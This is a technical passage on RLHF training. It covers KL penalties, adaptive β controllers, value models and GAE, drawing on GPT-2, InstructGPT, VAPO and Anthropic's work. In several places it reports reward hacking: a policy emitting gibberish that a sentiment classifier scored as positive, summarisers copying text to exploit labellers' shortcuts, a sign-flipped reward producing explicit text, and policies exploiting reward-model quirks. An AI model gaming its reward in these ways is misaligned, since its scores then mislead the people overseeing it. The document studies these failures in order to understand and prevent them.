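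If Ziegler and colleagues had put the log-ratio directly in the loss that the software differentiates, instead of in the reward, the penalty would have had no effect on average, whatever the value of β. The software would have computed ∇log π, which averages to zero by the same proof that justified baselines. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four ways of adding a KL penalty while training models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Ziegler and colleagues' choice trained stably and was the only one with an unbiased gradient when the samples were on-policy. One of the biased versions was also stable, while the other two became unstable or collapsed.

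The earlier formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty left out a constant. In full, it is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the penalised reward and averaging over the policy's responses cancels π_ref:

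E[R] = β log Z(x) − β D(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so the expected reward rises only when the divergence from π* falls. That divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum.

When the reward model changes, the new optimal policy π* depends only on the new scores and the reference policy, so in principle an earlier, flawed reward model has no effect on it. Clipping does not remove the earlier model's influence in this way, because it limits change relative to the policy left by the previous batch.

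The penalty can also make a mistake easier to reverse. Suppose a policy has two possible responses, A and B, that are equally likely under the reference policy, and the reward model wrongly scores A one point higher. Without a penalty, the probability of A would approach 1. With β = 0.5, it stops at 0.88. If a retrained reward model then scores B one point higher, the penalty and the new reward both push towards B, and the gradient is twice as large as it would be without the penalty.

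The protection this gives depends on β. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for the news summaries and 0.03 for TL;DR, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's output. At β = 0.1, the same one-point error would raise A's probability to 0.99995 before the penalty stopped it, because overrating a response by one point multiplies its relative weight by e^10, or about 22,000. At β = 0.03, the factor is about 300 trillion.

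In practice the policy may stop well short of its optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a smaller GPT-2 with a known reward by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by e^(r/β). After 2 million training responses, the length of their main experiments, there was still a significant gap between the trained policy and this estimate. Longer training largely closed the gap, so the length of training also limited how far the policy drifted from the reference.

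### What the penalty is for

According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty serves as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. On the style tasks, it is also part of the task definition, because people judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Splitting the penalty into two terms shows how it differs from a plain entropy bonus:

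−β D(π ‖ π_ref) = β × (entropy of π) + β × E[ log π_ref(y | x) ]

The entropy term rewards variety, and the other term rewards text that is likely under the reference policy, which for GPT-2 mostly means natural English.

One experiment shows that the entropy term isn't enough. Ziegler and colleagues replaced human judgments with a classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, that scored how positive a text was. Without the KL penalty, the policy responded to quite different prompts with the same gibberish, including the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier gave such text a 99.97% probability of being positive. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus made the gibberish somewhat more varied, but it scored just as well.

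Retraining the reward model might not have fixed this policy, because when people can only compare one piece of gibberish with another, their choices provide little information about what makes writing better. The penalty keeps the policy producing text that people can usefully compare.

### The adaptive controller

Two training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target distance and let a simple controller adjust β after every batch:

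e = clip((measured KL − target KL) / target KL, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

They set the target at 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment. For scale, a policy that kept only the best 1 in 400 of the reference policy's continuations, in their original proportions, would be about 6 nats from the reference policy.

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is (9 − 6)/6 = 0.5, which the controller caps at 0.2. β rises by 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, for example from 0.15 to 0.153. If the divergence stays too high, β keeps rising by 2% per batch and doubles after 35 batches. When the divergence is more than 20% below the target, β shrinks by 2% per batch.

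This slow response avoids sudden changes in the objective, but it also means that runs can exceed the target. In Hugging Face's reproduction, one run with a larger GPT-2 and the more aggressive optimiser reached 17.5 nats against a target of 6.

Schulman and colleagues had already tried an adaptive KL penalty as an alternative to clipping, but theirs measured the distance from the policy before each update. They doubled the penalty coefficient β when an update moved the policy more than 1.5 times the target distance, and halved it when the update moved the policy less than the target divided by 1.5. Their best target was 0.01 nats per update. Their method keeps each update small but would let the policy move any distance over many batches, whereas the GPT-2 controller regulates the total distance.

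### Nineteen retrainings

In the online experiments, people compared the policy's latest output throughout training. The policy wrote 2 million responses in all, and a formula set how many labels had to be in hand before it wrote response number n:

l(n) = l₀ + (L − l₀) · (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

Here l₀ is the number of labels collected before policy training began and L is the final total. The schedule puts most of the labelling early, with three-quarters of the later labels due by the halfway point. If the labellers fell behind, policy training paused. (In the 2017 robot and Atari experiments, by contrast, no process waited for the others.)

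Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model once before policy training began, then retrained it 19 times at equal intervals in the number of labels. Each time they started from the original GPT-2 with a new final layer, rather than from the previous reward model, and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. They had also tried using one network for both the reward model and the policy. With at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and 2 million responses for the policy, they could not train both well without overfitting the labels.

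After each retraining, Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled the reward model's scores, as in the 2017 experiments, but they set the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 on responses from the reference policy. This puts every version's scores on the same scale. Without the rescaling, retraining could change the effective strength of the KL penalty, because doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β.

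The summarisation runs used batches of 512, so 2 million responses made about 3,900 batches, an average of about 195 for each of the 20 versions of the reward model. Labels arrived faster at the start, so earlier versions were replaced sooner. By the formula, the first version was used for about 100 batches and the last for about 870.

Clipping could not have kept the policy close to its starting point for that long. In the earlier example, a rare response became the most likely one within 35 batches, even with a strict limit of 1.2 on every ratio. The reward model that was replaced soonest was used for nearly three times as many batches, during which its errors could move the policy in a wrong direction. When the reward model is flawed, clipping affects how smoothly the policy moves on each batch, but how far it moves overall depends on the KL penalty and on when the reward model is next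 retrained.

### Online and offline labels

Ziegler and colleagues also trained offline versions to test whether fresh labels were worth collecting. These used the same number of labels, but every label came from comparing the original model's responses, and the reward model stayed fixed. The table shows how often people preferred each version.

| Task | Labels | Online preferred | Offline preferred |
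|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| TL;DR summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

(The introduction to the same paper gives 71% for TL;DR.)

On the style tasks, fresh labels made no real difference, and offline policies trained on 5,000 and 20,000 labels did about equally well. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little data because a pretrained language model already represents sentiment well. The controller may also have helped, because it kept the style policies near a fixed distance from the text the reward model had been trained on.

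On summarisation, the online versions won clearly on both datasets. Each figure comes from 1,024 articles or posts, so the choice of texts adds an error of less than two percentage points. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, because runs with human labels were too expensive to repeat. The TL;DR policy trained on 60,000 labels lost to the one trained on 30,000 by 60% to 40%, which suggests that chance alone can shift a result by ten points. The advantage of online labels is somewhat larger than that and appears on both datasets, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

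ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, gives weaker support. On the news articles, the online version averaged 28.7 and the offline version 25.6, but Ziegler and colleagues say this gap may be largely noise. On TL;DR, the two versions scored almost the same, at 11.2 and 11.1.

The change in the policy suggests why fresh labels would matter more here. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-2 copied about 4% of the sentences in its TL;DR summaries word for word from the post, and afterwards it copied 71%. A reward model trained only on the original summaries would have had few examples of the copying it later had to score. Ziegler and colleagues reported that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate.

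### Policies that learned to copy

The policy copied 98% of the sentences in its news summaries from the articles, but it copied selectively. It usually began a summary with the article's first three words, but almost never did so when the article opened with an uninformative preamble. Ziegler and colleagues do not attribute this to the reward model, since the original GPT-2 also skipped preambles.

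The advantage of copying is accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset, the copying policy was accurate in 26 cases on TL;DR and 29 on news, compared with 6 on each for the original GPT-2. The researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, so copying may have been the easiest way to satisfy the labellers.

Labellers preferred the copying policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on news. They preferred simply copying the first three sentences even more often, 97% of the time on TL;DR and 89% on news. The researchers disagreed, writing in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. They suspect that labellers were working fast and took the shortcut of picking whichever summary was copied. When choosing one of four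 summaries on TL;DR, two of the researchers agreed 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices.

Retraining could not correct this problem. Fresh labels can correct a reward model that misjudges a new kind of output, but these labels came from people using the same shortcut, so each retraining made the reward model better at predicting judgements based on it. The policy was doing very well by the labellers' standard, so the reward model's scores and the human evaluation would both have looked good.

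A good starting model can keep a policy away from an exploit without making its output accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to a GPT-2 that had first learned from human-written summaries. It copied only 6% of its sentences on TL;DR and 30% on news, and it had the best ROUGE scores of their GPT-2 models. But it was accurate in only 11 of 30 cases on TL;DR and 20 of 30 on news, and labellers preferred the pure copier by 80% to 20% on TL;DR and by 74% to 26% on news.

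It is unclear how reliably this training setup produces careful copying. Hugging Face also tried the summarisation task, but found training slow and brittle, and had difficulty reproducing the copying even though the reward went up.

### A reward with the wrong sign

During one style experiment, a change to the code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole penalised reward would have turned the KL penalty into a bonus for drifting away from natural language, and the policy would probably have produced nonsense. But the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty as well, so the penalty still worked. In effect the policy maximised

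−r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The policy therefore learned to produce the worst-scoring text that was still fluent. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon produced only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They later suggested giving labellers something like the cord on a Toyota production line, so that anyone who noticed a problem could stop training.

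Both limits on the policy were in place throughout. The KL penalty arguably made the outcome worse, because it kept the harmful text readable. Such a penalty can keep a policy close to ordinary language, which includes plenty of text that nobody wants a model to produce.

### The case for batched collection

Ziegler and colleagues decided not to collect labels online again, although online labels had given the best summaries. Labelling, reward-model training and policy training all ran together, so a bug in any one broke the whole run, and it was hard to debug one part while the others kept changing.

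Label quality was an even bigger concern. Online training needed labels within about 30 minutes of generating a sample, which left little time to check them. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, some of that worker's labels might already have shaped the reward model. The company also mixed in test questions with known answers, but these used the original GPT-2's text, so they began to look different from the real questions as the policy changed. In an earlier version of the study, people rated single responses from 1 to 10, and their standards drifted as the policy's output changed, a problem that comparisons avoid.

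As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting a large batch of labels, training a reward model, freezing it, and training the policy against it. They would then collect labels on the new policy's output and repeat. Each stage could be checked separately, and labellers could take longer. They cite earlier work in which batched and online training performed about equally well in simulation on a simple dialogue task.

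The drawback of freezing the reward model is that its flaws can't be corrected while the policy is training. The policy can exploit any flaw until the run ends, so a limit on total drift has to hold for the entire run.

Later evidence favours fresher labels. Asghari and colleagues also tested a periodic schedule, retraining both the reward model and the policy from their starting points after every 25,600 comparisons. They report that shorter periods bring larger gains but soon require too much computation, and they recommend small, continual updates to both networks instead. However, their labels came from a reward model, which answered instantly and consistently. The simulation therefore leaves out the difficulties of working with people, which were the main ones that put Ziegler and colleagues off online collection.

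## InstructGPT in 2022 and the value model as baseline

Three years after the GPT-2 experiments, OpenAI used much the same method to make GPT-3 follow written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting models, called InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion.

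PPO needs an estimate of how well a response was going before each token to determine which tokens made it better or worse. In InstructGPT, this estimate came from a value model, a network trained alongside the policy. The value model learns from the reward model's past scores, so its predictions go out of date when the reward model changes. How much this distorts the policy's training depends largely on a setting called λ.

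### The reinforcement-learning stage

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that PPO has to coordinate four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model, which predicts the remaining reward at every position in the response. PPO updates only the policy and the value model.

The InstructGPT policies had 1.3, 6 or 175 billion parameters, but the reward model and value model always had 6 billion. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the value model. The larger size would also have made PPO require much more compute.

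Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives up to 36 pairs. Most of the responses came from supervised models and some from earlier PPO policies. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, each response appeared in up to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch. They used one reward model for policies of all sizes and kept it fixed while the policies trained.

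As in the GPT-2 experiments, each token's reward r_t is its share of the KL penalty, here with β = 0.02, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted them to make example answers written by labellers average zero.

Each policy generated 256,000 responses to about 31,000 different prompts, roughly an eighth as many responses as in the main GPT-2 runs. Training used 500 batches of 512 responses, each split into eight parts, and took one gradient step per part, with clipping at 0.2, for a total of 4,000 steps.

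### The pretraining mix and the KL coefficient

PPO made the models worse at some standard language tasks. To counter this, Ouyang and colleagues added a second term to the objective, which rewards the policy for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text:

objective = E[ penalised reward ] + c · E[ log π(pretraining text) ], with c = 27.8

InstructGPT's training used eight pretraining examples for every response, which doubled the training time. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

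| Task | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining mix. When Ouyang and colleagues removed the mix on the smallest model and raised β as high as 2, 100 times the usual value, the losses on these tasks remained and the reward fell sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty measures drift only on the policy's own responses to the training prompts. It does not directly penalize changes in how the policy handles other text, whereas the pretraining term does.

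The KL penalty was still necessary with the mix in place. When Ouyang and colleagues varied β and had people rate the results, the best ratings came at around 0.01 to 0.02, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results. At β = 2, doubling a response's probability reduces the reward by 2 × log 2 = 1.4 points, so the policy can hardly change. At β = 0.02, the reduction is only 0.014 points. At β = 0 there is no penalty, as in the GPT-2 run that produced gibberish.

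Even with clipping, training was sensitive to the learning rate. For the two smaller models, every run without the pretraining mix diverged when the learning rate exceeded about 0.000008. Runs with the mix were less sensitive.

### Generalized advantage estimation

In a response of several hundred tokens, a single score at the end gives little indication of which ones earned it. A value model provides an estimate after every token, and the changes in this estimate can be used to assign credit. Let V_t be the predicted reward still to come just before token t is chosen. The temporal-difference error for that token is

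δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t,

where the prediction after the last token is zero. A positive δ means that things look better after the token than before it. (The general formula multiplies V_{t+1} by a discount rate, but Ouyang and colleagues applied no discount.)

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined these errors into an estimate of the advantage, known as GAE:

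A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …, with λ between 0 and 1

In a simple example without the KL penalty, a three-token response receives a final reward of 1. The value model predicts 0.2 before the first token, 0.5 before the second and 0.4 before the third. The three errors are then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

| Token | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
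|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.80 | +0.75 | +0.30 |
| Second | +0.50 | +0.47 | −0.10 |
| Third | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and each token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before that token. The second token gets +0.5 because the final reward was higher than predicted. With λ = 0, each token's advantage is its own δ, so the second token gets −0.1 because the predicted reward was slightly lower after it than before. If the value model is accurate, −0.1 is the better estimate because it doesn't depend on which third token happened to be sampled.

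Writing out the first token's advantage shows where the risk lies:

A₁ = [ (1 − λ) V₂ + λ(1 − λ) V₃ + λ² R ] − V₁

R is the final reward. The expression in brackets estimates the expected reward once the first token is chosen, and its weights add up to 1. At λ = 0.95 they are 5%, 4.75% and 90.25%. V₁ is only a baseline, so errors in it add noise but no bias. V₂ and V₃ are computed after the token is chosen and replace part of the reward. If they are wrong, the gradient is wrong on average, and more samples will not correct it. Schulman and colleagues consider such bias more harmful than noise because it can make training settle on a poor solution even with unlimited data.

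In tests of GAE on simulated robots, values of λ between about 0.92 and 0.99 usually worked best, and λ = 0 was too biased to work well. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives 0.95 as the common practical choice. But the walking robots collected reward at every time step, so many noisy rewards added up. A language model usually receives one score at the end, so the case for a λ below 1 is weaker.

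### When the reward changes and the value model does not

Suppose developers replace the reward model, and the new one scores the three-token response 0 instead of 1. The value model still predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4.

| Token | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.20 | −0.16 | +0.30 |
| Second | −0.50 | −0.48 | −0.10 |
| Third | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

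With λ = 1, the first token's advantage changes from +0.8 to −0.2. The outdated predictions serve only as baselines, so the gradient is unbiased for the new reward, though noisier than necessary. With λ = 0, the first token's advantage stays at +0.3 whatever score the new reward model gives. The update still makes that opening more likely because the value model's predictions reflect the old reward model, which tended to give higher scores to responses that began this way.

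Q-learning's buffer of old scores causes a similar problem, but developers can rescore the buffer. A value model stores its old scores in its parameters, so developers have to retrain it.

The three-token example looks almost safe at λ = 0.95 only because the response is so short. The weight of the final reward in a token's advantage is 0.95 raised to the number of tokens that follow. For the first token, that weight is 31% in a 24-token continuation, like those in the GPT-2 style experiments, and 0.6% in a 100-token response. InstructGPT's responses could run to 1,000 tokens. At that length, the advantages of early tokens with λ = 0.95 depend almost entirely on the value model, much as they would with λ = 0.

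Replacing the reward model can do harm even if the new one has the same preferences. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, and the old reward model scored them 0.4 while the new one scores them 1. The value model still predicts 0.4 at every point. With λ = 0, the token that ends the response gets an advantage of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and every other token gets 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The policy therefore learns to stop early, although stopping early gains nothing. If the new scores were lower than the old ones, it would learn to write longer responses. With λ = 1, every token gets 0.6, and the effect cancels on average. A constant shift in the reward is harmless on average when the value model is only a baseline, but not when its predictions replace part of the reward. This is another reason to put each new reward model on the same scale as the last one, as Ziegler and colleagues did with GPT-2.

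The value model's speed of recovery depends on its own training targets, which also use a λ. With λ = 1, the target at every position is the final reward, while with λ = 0 it is the value model's prediction at the next position. In the example with λ = 0, the prediction before the third token would be trained toward the new score of 0, but the prediction before the second would be trained toward the outdated 0.4, and the one before the first toward the outdated 0.5. Even if every refit matched its targets perfectly, the correction would move back only one token per refit. At λ = 0.95 it would move back about 20 tokens per refit and need about 50 refits to reach the start of a 1,000-token response, whereas at λ = 1 it would need only one.

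After a change of reward, it is probably safest to pause policy training and refit the value model with λ = 1. The new reward model can rescore the latest batch for this, so new text isn't necessary. But the policy should then be trained on a fresh batch, because once the value model has closely fitted a batch, its errors there are near zero and leave the policy almost nothing to learn from. Schulman and colleagues always updated the policy before the value model for this reason. If pausing the policy isn't practical, its training could continue with λ = 1 for a while, despite the added noise.

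Conservative updates help here regardless of how accurate the reward model is. The value model has to follow both the policy and the reward, which is easier when the policy changes slowly. Developers often give the value model a higher learning rate so that it can keep up. Zheng and colleagues used a rate about three times the policy's. Schulman and colleagues, by contrast, limited how much the value model could change on each batch to keep it from overfitting the latest data. This is sensible when the reward is fixed, but it would slow the recovery after a reward change.

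The value model's predictions also include the KL penalty, so changing β or replacing the reference policy makes them outdated even if the reward model stays the same.

### Starting from the reward model

Ouyang and colleagues initialised the value model as a copy of the reward model. This seems natural, because both networks read text and output a number, and a copy of a new reward model would at least start with the new preferences. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with starting from the supervised language model, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained mostly on simulated human judgments. Starting from the reward model raised the reward much more effectively, but the experiment was preliminary and the paper gives no figures for it.

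The same choice can ruin training on long responses. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason at length about problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. A rule-based checker gave 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. With ordinary PPO, responses soon became much shorter and accuracy fell.

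The checker had no reason to favour short answers, so Yuan and colleagues examined the advantages and found that they were systematically higher for early tokens than for late ones. They traced this to initialising the value model from the reward model. A reward model learns to score only complete responses, and it tends to give an unfinished one a low score because it is unfinished. A value model should predict how the response will turn out. When it starts as a copy of the reward model, its predictions rise as the response nears completion, and GAE credits each rise to the latest token. If predictions rise by 0.01 per token, then at λ = 0.95 a token far from the end gains 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2 in advantage, while a token with ten rises left, including its own, gains only 0.08.

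Yuan and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to this pattern. The earlier example with equally good responses suggests a more specific mechanism, in which the value model underrates every unfinished response and so makes finishing look better than it is.

The two results don't really conflict. Dubois and colleagues used λ = 1, so errors in the value model could not bias the policy, and their models wrote responses of fewer than 300 tokens. Yuan and colleagues used λ = 0.95 on far longer text.

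### Repairs for long responses

Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO and called the result VC-PPO. Before training the policy, they froze it and trained the value model on its responses, using the actual final rewards as targets. They also set λ to 1 for the value model's targets and to 0.95 for the policy's advantages. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of the AIME problems and VC-PPO solved 41.9%. GRPO, which has no value model, solved 35.8%.

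Accuracy after 100 steps of policy training depended on how long the value model had trained beforehand. It was 20.6% with 50 steps of preliminary training, 30.1% with 100, and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting in the longest case. The value model's error fell quickly at first and then more slowly, which they interpret as the model first getting the range of its predictions right and then learning which tokens help. If that holds after a reward change too, a brief warm-up would correct the scale of the predictions but leave much of the old reward model's ranking in place.

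For the policy, a λ slightly below 1 worked best. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The noise at λ = 1 evidently lowered accuracy, at least with a fixed reward. VC-PPO without separate values of λ also scored 29.4%, but three of its four reported scores match those of the run with λ = 1 for the policy, so the two may be the same run. If so, the comparison does not show what happens when the value model learns from targets with λ = 0.95.

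Yuan and colleagues also argue that the policy can use any value function without additional bias, but the example with the outdated value model is a counterexample whenever λ is below 1. Their derivation removes the baseline term, which adds no bias, but leaves the predictions that replace later reward, which can.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, extended the method, with a λ for the policy that depends on the length of the response:

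λ = 1 − 1/(αl), where l is the number of tokens and α = 0.05

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. They made seven changes to PPO and removed them one at a time to see which mattered. The table shows average accuracy on the 2024 AIME over 32 attempts per problem.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| VAPO without preliminary training of the value model | 11% |
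| VAPO without separate values of λ | 33% |
| VAPO with a λ that ignores length | 45% |
| Full VAPO | 60% |
| DAPO, a method without a value model | 50% |

The three most important changes all concerned the value model and its use. Removing any one of the other four left accuracy between 46% and 55%. Three repeats of the full method all peaked at 60% to 61%, so the largest gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

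The formula adapts λ to the length, but the final reward still has almost no direct effect on the beginning of a response. For the first token, the reward's weight is approximately e^(−1/α). At α = 0.05 that is e^(−20), or about two billionths, at any length, so effectively all of the first token's training signal comes from the value model's predictions. This evidently works well when the value model is accurate. But if the reward changed partway through training, most of each response would still be trained on the old reward until the value model learned the new one. VC-PPO and VAPO did not test this case, because their checkers' rules never changed.

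### Best Practice Critic Optimization

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) used a deliberately easy test to look for the causes of instability. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 1,500 iterations on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound training method should reach a reward of nearly 100% on these problems, so any failure points to the method.

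Ordinary PPO with λ = 1 improved at first and then collapsed. The value model's predictions cannot bias the gradient at λ = 1, so such bias did not cause the collapse. PPO's clipping limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Replacing it with a limit on the change in the probability itself made training stable, but lowering λ to 0.99 made it unstable again. Qi and colleagues then kept λ at 0.99 as a stress test and looked for changes that would make training stable despite errors in the value model.

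One cause was that the value model could predict impossible rewards. The actual rewards were 0 or 1, but some predictions lay well outside that range. They therefore passed the network's raw output z through a function that cannot leave it:

V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) · (1/2 + arctan(z)/π)

On a scale from 0 to 1, an output of 0 gives 0.5 and an output of 10 gives only 0.97. With this bound, the reward approached 100%.

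Training the value model on final rewards, as in VC-PPO, improved stability further. The experiment also showed that explained variance, which developers often use to check a value model, can be misleading. It is near 1 when predictions closely match their targets. With targets computed using λ = 0.99, explained variance quickly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. These targets were easy to match because they consisted largely of the value model's own earlier predictions. After a reward change, the same check could make an outdated value model look accurate. Comparing its predictions with the new final rewards would avoid this.

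Qi and colleagues also stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch to a fixed spread. True advantages shrink as the policy approaches the optimum, so rescaling amplifies the remaining noise. In the small test, removing this step barely changed the training reward and improved accuracy on problems outside the training set. They also adopted VAPO's length-dependent λ, but with α = 0.4, which gives the final reward a weight of about 8% for the first token. This weight is still small, but it would leave far more room for a new reward model to correct an old one.

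Larger experiments compared the method, which uses a value model, with one that has no value model and averages the rewards of 16 responses to each prompt. The first sampled one response per prompt, and both used the same total number of responses. When trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems, the method with a value model did better on both those problems and the 2025 AIME. In tests with two 30-billion-parameter models, it did better with one and roughly the same with the other. When another language model graded open-ended answers against a list of criteria, the method with a value model learned faster, but the one without eventually caught up.

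Training the value model beforehand made no difference in the small test, so Qi and colleagues skipped it there. In the larger experiments, they trained only the value model for the first 15 iterations. How much warm-up a value model needs seems to depend on the task and on how the model is initialized.

Some of these repairs would be awkward with a learned reward model. The bound requires a known range of rewards, but Bradley-Terry scores have no natural limits. A retrained reward model could give scores outside the range developers chose for the previous one, and the value model could not predict those scores. Without rescaled advantages, the size of the policy's updates also depends on the scale of the scores, which retraining can change.

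### Benefits and costs of a value model

The main argument for a value model is that it can assign credit within a response. In a long mathematical argument, one bad step may spoil an otherwise good solution, and a good value model would lower its prediction at that step. Using the average reward of whole responses as the baseline gives every token in a response the same advantage, including the tokens in the bad step. Yue and colleagues therefore expect value models to have the higher performance ceiling, and VAPO's lead over DAPO supports this view to some extent. But VAPO also differs from DAPO in other ways, such as an extra term that trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers.

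A value model also allows training on a single response per prompt, so a batch can cover more prompts. Qi and colleagues used this approach. VAPO instead sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, and accuracy fell by five points when Yue and colleagues returned to one response per prompt.

Developers discard the value model after training, so they can give it information hidden from the policy, which is another possible advantage. Qi and colleagues gave it the reference answers to the mathematics problems. On the large problem set, this sped up learning and raised AIME accuracy. On the small one, accuracy outside the training set rose faster but began to fall sooner.

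But a value model is another large network that developers have to store and train. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, so its 6-billion-parameter value model added little. Many later systems use a value model as large as the policy, which takes much more computation and memory. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison, which matched the number of responses, leaves out this extra computation and memory. A value model also adds settings to tune, and the AIME experiments show that the usual defaults can make PPO fail completely.

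A value model has another drawback when the reward model changes during training, because its predictions still reflect past scores. A baseline that averages the scores of other responses to the same prompt, as in DeepSeekMath, uses only the current reward model's scores, so it adjusts with the first batch after a change.

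## Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2, with new reward models in rounds

Developers can avoid problems from an outdated value model by discarding it, along with the policy, each time they replace the reward model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic describe doing this about once a week. They added new human comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on the mixture, trained a new policy against it, and had people talk to that policy to produce the next comparisons. Meta took a similar approach with Llama 2 the following year.

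Anthropic's largest models had 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at every turn. They picked the more helpful response in helpfulness tasks, while in harmlessness tasks they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Anthropic then trained the reward model to score the more harmful response lower.

### Scoring a policy with a second reward model

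Bai and colleagues wanted to know when a policy starts to exploit its reward model. Asking people is the most direct test, but it is slow and expensive, so they split their comparisons into two halves and fitted a separate reward model to each. They trained the policy against the first reward model and used the second only to score the policy's responses.

The two scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model scored the policy higher than the second did, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit quirks the first model had learned from its half of the data.

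This test cannot detect errors that both halves share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. For example, crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, and both reward models could have learned to favour these. Overoptimisation may therefore have begun well before 150,000 samples.

They repeated the test with seven sizes of model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and concluded that larger reward models are more robust. Small policies trained against reward models of their own size eventually scored poorly on a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Larger reward models also separated good policies from bad ones more clearly. However, nearly all the comparisons involved text from 52-billion-parameter models, so the smaller policies wrote text unlike anything in the data, and some of their runs became unstable.

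Crowdworkers eventually compared snapshots of the final policies. The policies improved a good deal during training, but less than the reward model predicted. Much of the gap arose because a policy wrote only one reply to an existing conversation during training, whereas in the human test the competing policies had also written all the previous replies.

### Why reward rises with the square root of KL divergence

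For much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Doubling the gain in reward therefore took about four times the divergence.

Bai and colleagues explain this by treating the trained policy π as a small change to the initial policy π₀. In symbols,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · (1 + ε h(x, y)),

where h describes which responses become more or less likely and ε is the size of the change. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so h averages to zero under π₀. With E denoting an average under π₀, the gain in expected reward is

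gain = ε E[h r],

which is proportional to ε. For the divergence, log(1 + εh) is approximately εh − ε²h²/2, so

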